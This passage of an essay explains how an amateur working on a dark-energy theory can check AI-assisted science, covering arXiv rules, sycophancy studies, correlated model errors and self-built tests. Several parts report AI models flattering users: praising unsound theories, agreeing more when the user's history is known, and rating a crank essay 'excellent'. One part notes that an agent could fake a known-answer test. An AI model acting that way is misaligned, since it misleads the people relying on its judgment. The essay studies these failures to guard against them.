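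Kusumegi and colleagues found that shortcuts for judging papers, like the quality of the prose, were failing while output was rising. Little would be lost if those shortcuts let readers pick out the ten best papers from 240 at a glance.

Authors also learn less from silence than they used to. Suppose that editors with plenty of time reply to 90 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones. Silence then cuts the odds that a paper is sound to a seventh of what they were, so an author who gets no answer has good reason to worry. If editors get so many submissions that they reply to only 5 percent of sound papers and 3 percent of unsound ones, silence lowers the odds by only about 2 percent, and the author learns about as little from it as the surveyor who wrote to famous physicists did.

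An archive or a journal can protect its reviewers from a surge in submissions by turning people away. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories after receiving about five times its usual number, as Shah and Levy recount. Federal courts can't stop accepting cases, so anyone who sues will get some kind of ruling, though the wait may be long because only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

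### Who gets through the door

ArXiv, where most new work in theoretical physics appears first, used to accept a first paper from anyone with an email address at a reputable academic institution. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page for mathematicians, lists an exception for people who have an institutional address and have already co-authored a paper on arXiv. The surveyor has no institutional address, so he would have needed an endorser under the old rule as well, but now many newcomers from universities are also looking for one.

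In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI model wrote, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Particle News gives invented references and leftover chatbot instructions as examples. After the ban, the author may post only papers that have passed peer review elsewhere. A moderator has to document the evidence, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal. Research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale.

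The penalty gives authors a good reason to look up their references, and a paper with a fake one probably has other faults. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in papers that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But the rule can only be applied to errors that are beyond dispute. The surveyor's paper on dark energy could get w wrong without breaking any rule about AI if it had 40 genuine references and no trace of a chatbot.

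LessWrong, the forum where the warning about AI-assisted breakthroughs appeared, has tried to make authors responsible for their content. A March 2025 policy allowed people to write with AI but required them to vouch for everything in the result and leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. This should stop people who know they haven't checked. But the surveyor could agree to it in good faith, because after a year of reading the model's explanations he believes he understands his theory.

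Endorsement filters out more bad work, but also some good work. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 outsiders who each try to post a theory, 20 have a sound one. If endorsers accept five of the sound theories and 20 of the other 980, the share of sound papers among those posted rises from 2 percent to 20 percent, which helps readers. But 15 of the 20 authors with a sound theory never get it posted, and like the 960 others who were turned away, they may not find out whether anything is wrong with it.

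*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, describes a complaint to arXiv about its endorsement rule, with a proposal to let newcomers submit papers provisionally for internal review. Such review would need reviewers with time to spare. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only the researcher's side of the exchange.

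An outsider could try to persuade an endorser by writing clearly and citing the right papers, but AI has made both easy. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to rely more on an author's reputation and institution. This would most hurt amateurs with sound theories, because they have neither.

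## Creating a check where the domain supplies none

The surveyor has no institution, reputation or endorser, so nobody is obliged to read his theory of dark energy. He can still set up some checks himself. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 forum post by eggsyntax, gives a procedure for people in his position. Many of them have had conversations like those in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which a model praised supposed solutions to quantum gravity or dark matter over 15 to 60 exchanges and rarely suggested asking a professional.

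### A fresh model and a registered prediction

The procedure begins with a test that takes a few minutes. The surveyor picks a leading model that he has never discussed the theory with. He opens a new account, or at least turns off the model's memory, and before seeing the answer he decides how much it will count. Then he attaches a document and asks whether the project is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is right. He also asks the model to consider several hypotheses about the project, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the author. Asking for the email implies that the author is someone else.

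The surveyor then states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that would show if it were false, and publicly registers his prediction before running the experiment. If the theory survives, he circulates a short account with links to the registration and the data.

Some evidence supports hiding the user's history and wishes from the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then asked models for personal advice with and without that history. A stored user profile raised excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.1. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about choices such as a name for a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in all but one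 of them, and by 24 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the models also agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", so amateurs who sound unsure may get more flattery than those who sound confident. However, these questions had no right answers, and models may agree less readily about physics.

The document's framing of the problem remains visible even when its author is hidden. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), instructions against sycophancy cut positive feedback on arguments from about half to between 14 and 27 percent, but at least 93 percent of the advice still followed the user's framing. The surveyor's document treats the amount of dark energy as the thing to explain, so a fresh model may judge how well he explains it without asking whether the expansion of his universe would speed up. He should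 also avoid using the model that wrote the document, because AI judges tend to favour text they recognise as their own, a bias that *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tries to reduce.

Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to decide in advance how much weight to give the answer. In the comments, eggsyntax argues that people who don't do this find it easy to dismiss an answer they didn't want. Knowing about sycophancy is probably not enough, since even the warned users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations were sometimes misled.

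### What the commenters objected to

The commenter Charlie Steiner thought the experimental step was the weakest part of the post. Scientists also do useful work when they observe, build equipment or find a simpler explanation of known results, often leaving the experiment to someone else. He feared that readers would see the requirements as a way to shut them out. He would ask instead whether they know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists.

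Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the step, because if the post said that science doesn't always need a testable hypothesis, people who had been fooled would conclude that their own theory was one of the exceptions. This is a reasonable choice for a short warning, but failing the step doesn't show that a theory is wrong. For example, a theorist who derived general relativity's equations in a simpler way would have no new prediction to register.

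Another commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new but matter to nobody. For example, counting the people in a classroom yields a testable claim that no paper has made before. Eggsyntax replied that importance was too subjective for a procedure with such a narrow purpose. The commenter also suggested asking a model to search for earlier work instead of asking it whether an idea is new. This is good advice because the surveyor can open a paper the model finds and check whether it contains his formula.

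The procedure may also discourage people with sound ideas. One reader recognised their own project in the post's list of warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". The experts the reader had written to never replied, and the reader carried on in constant dread, hoping that peer review would eventually force someone to evaluate the work. Eggsyntax was horrified by the thought of discouraging a future Feynman, but said that models given the prompt still tried to give projects the benefit of the doubt.

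Some models gave too much praise. A commenter tried the prompt on what they called a "crank-flavored" essay about ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it "excellent and insightful", while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty. Eggsyntax, who had seen similar behaviour, planned to stop recommending Gemini.

### Which model to ask now

The post recommended GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1, both long out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence for choosing a model. It tests models by asking them to prove mathematical claims that recent papers have refuted. A model gets full marks for recognising that the claim is false, two thirds for admitting that it can't prove the claim, and nothing for presenting a proof.

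On the August 2026 claims, GPT-6 Astra presented no false proofs in 168 responses. It identified the claim as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it could not prove it. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 40 percent, below the 67 percent it would have got by always giving up, although it was slightly better than Opus that month at answering research questions correctly. An amateur who chose a checker by its ability to solve problems could therefore choose badly.

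These results favour recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, at least for mathematics. But the questions were short and precise, and showed no sign that the user cared about the answer. In medicine, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, so a model that does well on average may still give a sycophantic answer to the surveyor's question.

### One sound claim in 1,000

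Even a good checker leaves a problem if sound theories are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose that one amateur claim in 1,000 is sound, and that a fresh model approves 90 percent of sound claims and 10 percent of unsound ones. Out of 100,000 claims, 100 are sound, and the model approves 90 of them. It also approves 9,990 of the 99,900 unsound ones. The chance that an approved claim is sound is

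90/(90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9%

The approval makes the claim about nine times as likely to be sound, but the claim is still almost certainly wrong. If one claim in 20 were sound, approval would raise the chance to 32 percent, so an approved claim is much more likely to be sound when it comes from a group whose ideas are more often good.

A rejected claim has about one chance in 9,000 of being sound, but the model still rejects ten of the 100 sound claims. The people who made those ten claims are the ones the commenters worried about. They would be wise to look at the reasons for the rejection as well as the verdict.

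### Why a second opinion adds so little

Like the second reviewer of the 600 proofs, a second model with the same error rates helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and in practice models often do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

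Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If both shares are 10 percent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. With one method of reading each model's verdict from its internal activity, ρ averaged 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. The table applies these figures to the 100,000 claims, assuming that mistakes about sound claims overlap to the same degree.

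| The two models' mistakes | Unsound claims both approve | Sound claims both approve | Chance that a claim with two approvals is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 999 | 81 | 7.5% |
| Different families (ρ = 0.26) | 3,337 | 83 | 2.4% |
| Same family (ρ = 0.36) | 4,236 | 84 | 2.0% |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 9,990 | 90 | 0.9% |

Picking the second model from another company helps only slightly, and Gorbett and colleagues found that it didn't consistently reduce how often both models accepted the same false claim. Accuracy matters more. If a single model approved only 1 percent of unsound claims, a claim it approved would have an 8.3 percent chance of being sound, which is higher than if two weaker models had independently approved it.

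Asking many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine verdicts carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Those models are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

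A second model is more useful for its objections than for its vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so voting sometimes rejected a correct answer. If one model out of five objects that the surveyor's dark energy thins out like matter, he shouldn't let the other four outvote it. He can look for a way to test the objection.

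### Calculating the age of the universe

The surveyor has no quick test for his theory as a whole, but he can reduce part of it to a calculation. For example, he could have an agent write a program that works out the age of the universe by running its expansion backwards.

Before he runs the program on his own theory, it should reproduce a known result. With the expansion rate at a standard value of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, a universe of 30 percent matter and 70 percent constant dark energy is about 13.5 billion years old, and one containing only matter is about 9.3 billion. Free calculators written by astronomers give the same figures, so he can check them without relying on the AI model. If the program gets both right, a bad result for his theory is less likely to be due to a bug.

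He then enters his own formula and gets 9.3 billion years. Astronomers have found stars more than 12 billion years old, so his formula makes the universe younger than some of its stars. He has found a serious fault without knowing what w is. This check takes an evening, gives a clear answer, and doesn't depend on the model if he runs the program himself. It covers only the history of the expansion, so a theory that passed could still be wrong about everything else.

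A model can pass a known-answer test from memory. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), 14 models tried to work out laws from data. All of them recovered the published form of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, but none found the full law hidden in the data. An agent could likewise write a program that returns the textbook age of the universe without calculating it correctly. The surveyor can guard against this by testing the program on an unusual mixture, such as 40 percent matter and 60 percent dark energy, for which the answer should be about 12.4 billion years.

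He also has to think of calculating the age in the first place. A model can suggest tests, but he shouldn't rely on it to pick the best one. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose and rank small experiments based on recent papers about language technology. AI reviewers judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but choosing by the models' rankings was not clearly better than choosing the first experiment they had written down. If a test takes only an evening, the surveyor might as well run several.

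For a mathematical claim, he could ask a model to translate it into Lean and have someone experienced in Lean confirm the formal statement, as Dekoninck and colleagues do for their test. He would learn little from a failed attempt at a proof, because the best of the general-purpose models they list, Claude Opus 5.5, proved only 47 percent of the theorems in the test's September edition, all of which were true. Even if Lean accepted a proof that dark energy with a constant share of the total density has w = 0, he would still not know whether real dark energy behaves that way.

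If he had registered his prediction first, he could not have set k to 0.7 after looking up the answer. But registration helps only if the prediction distinguishes his theory from its rivals. Predicting that the universe is expanding would not, because almost any theory of dark energy predicts that. His theory also predicts that the expansion is slowing, which existing measurements already rule out. Registration can't help with most theories of quantum gravity, because they offer no experiment whose result could be predicted in advance.

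### Planting an error

The surveyor can also test the fresh model. He copies 20 short derivations from a cosmology textbook, changes a sign or drops a factor in ten of them, and gives each to the model in a separate conversation. If it finds only four of the ten errors, its failure to find one in his own derivation means little. He needs the ten unaltered derivations because a model that flagged every derivation as wrong would also catch every planted error.

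Twenty derivations give only a rough measure. A model that misses one error in four would still find all ten planted errors about one time in 18. The bigger weakness is that he can plant only the kinds of error he understands. His own mistake was to overlook a consequence of a formula, and a model that is good at spotting wrong signs may still miss that kind of mistake.

Experts can plant subtler errors. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up an invented discovery by the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO: a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models flagged this. None flagged that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would have been too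 low. The models had been asked to write a paper, not review one, and newer models may do better. But Collins and colleagues say that devising the prompt took quite a bit of expertise, which the surveyor doesn't have.

He could test the model on claims that experts have already rejected, as the test with refuted mathematical claims does. For example, he could give it an old theory of dark energy without the author's name and see whether it finds the published objection. But the model might just recall that objection, which it can't do for his own theory because no objection to it has been published.

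### One question for a specialist

A physicist who would never read the surveyor's paper might still answer one question from him. The group with 40 hours a month for strangers' theories could read 20 papers at two hours each, or answer 480 questions at five minutes each. The surveyor might ask, "If dark energy is always the same fraction of the total density, and the rest is matter, can the expansion speed up?" A graduate student in cosmology, who has no reason to please him, could tell him clearly that it can't.

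To find the right question, he first has to break his theory into steps. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a test of AI on mathematical conjectures, includes instructions for auditing a proof. The auditor restates the exact claim, lists the decisive steps, identifies the earliest one that fails, and separates the facts it has verified from those the author merely asserts. If the surveyor has a fresh model audit his paper this way, he can ask a specialist about the first important step that nobody has verified.

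The specialist answers only what the amateur asks. If he asks whether the total density of the universe equals 3M²H², the specialist will say yes, and he may believe that a physicist has confirmed his theory. A more open question, such as which test a theory of this kind usually fails first, takes longer to answer but could reveal a problem he hadn't thought of. One commenter on eggsyntax's post advised people to show a researcher one or two brief results and ask what to do next.

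### Questions that resist every measure

An amateur can't use any of these measures to find out which of two untestable theories is true. Suppose two approaches to quantum gravity both reproduce Mercury's orbit, contain no mathematical errors, and differ only near the Planck energy. No one knows which is right, so there is no answer to check a judge's verdict against. Specialists can explain which approach they prefer, but they can't show that they are right.

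Models may still give confident and consistent answers. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, compared how people and models judged whether research questions had been "substantially resolved". Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items. Corrected for chance, their agreement with each other was about three times as high as that among the human judges. But neither model agreed with the professional judges any better than another person did, and according to the study, no judge can be validated against a reference that doesn't exist. If the surveyor asked both models which approach to quantum gravity was more promising, he might well get the same answer twice and take it for confirmation.

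Judgements of importance are hard to check for the same reason. A specialist can say that nobody in the field is working on a problem, but not whether the problem is worth working on. An amateur who hasn't yet chosen a problem can avoid much of this difficulty by following Breen's advice to pick one with a clear test.

An amateur who has already decided to work on quantum gravity can at least reject any theory that gets Mercury's orbit wrong. If two theories both get it right, the fact that an AI model rates one higher is not a good reason to choose it.
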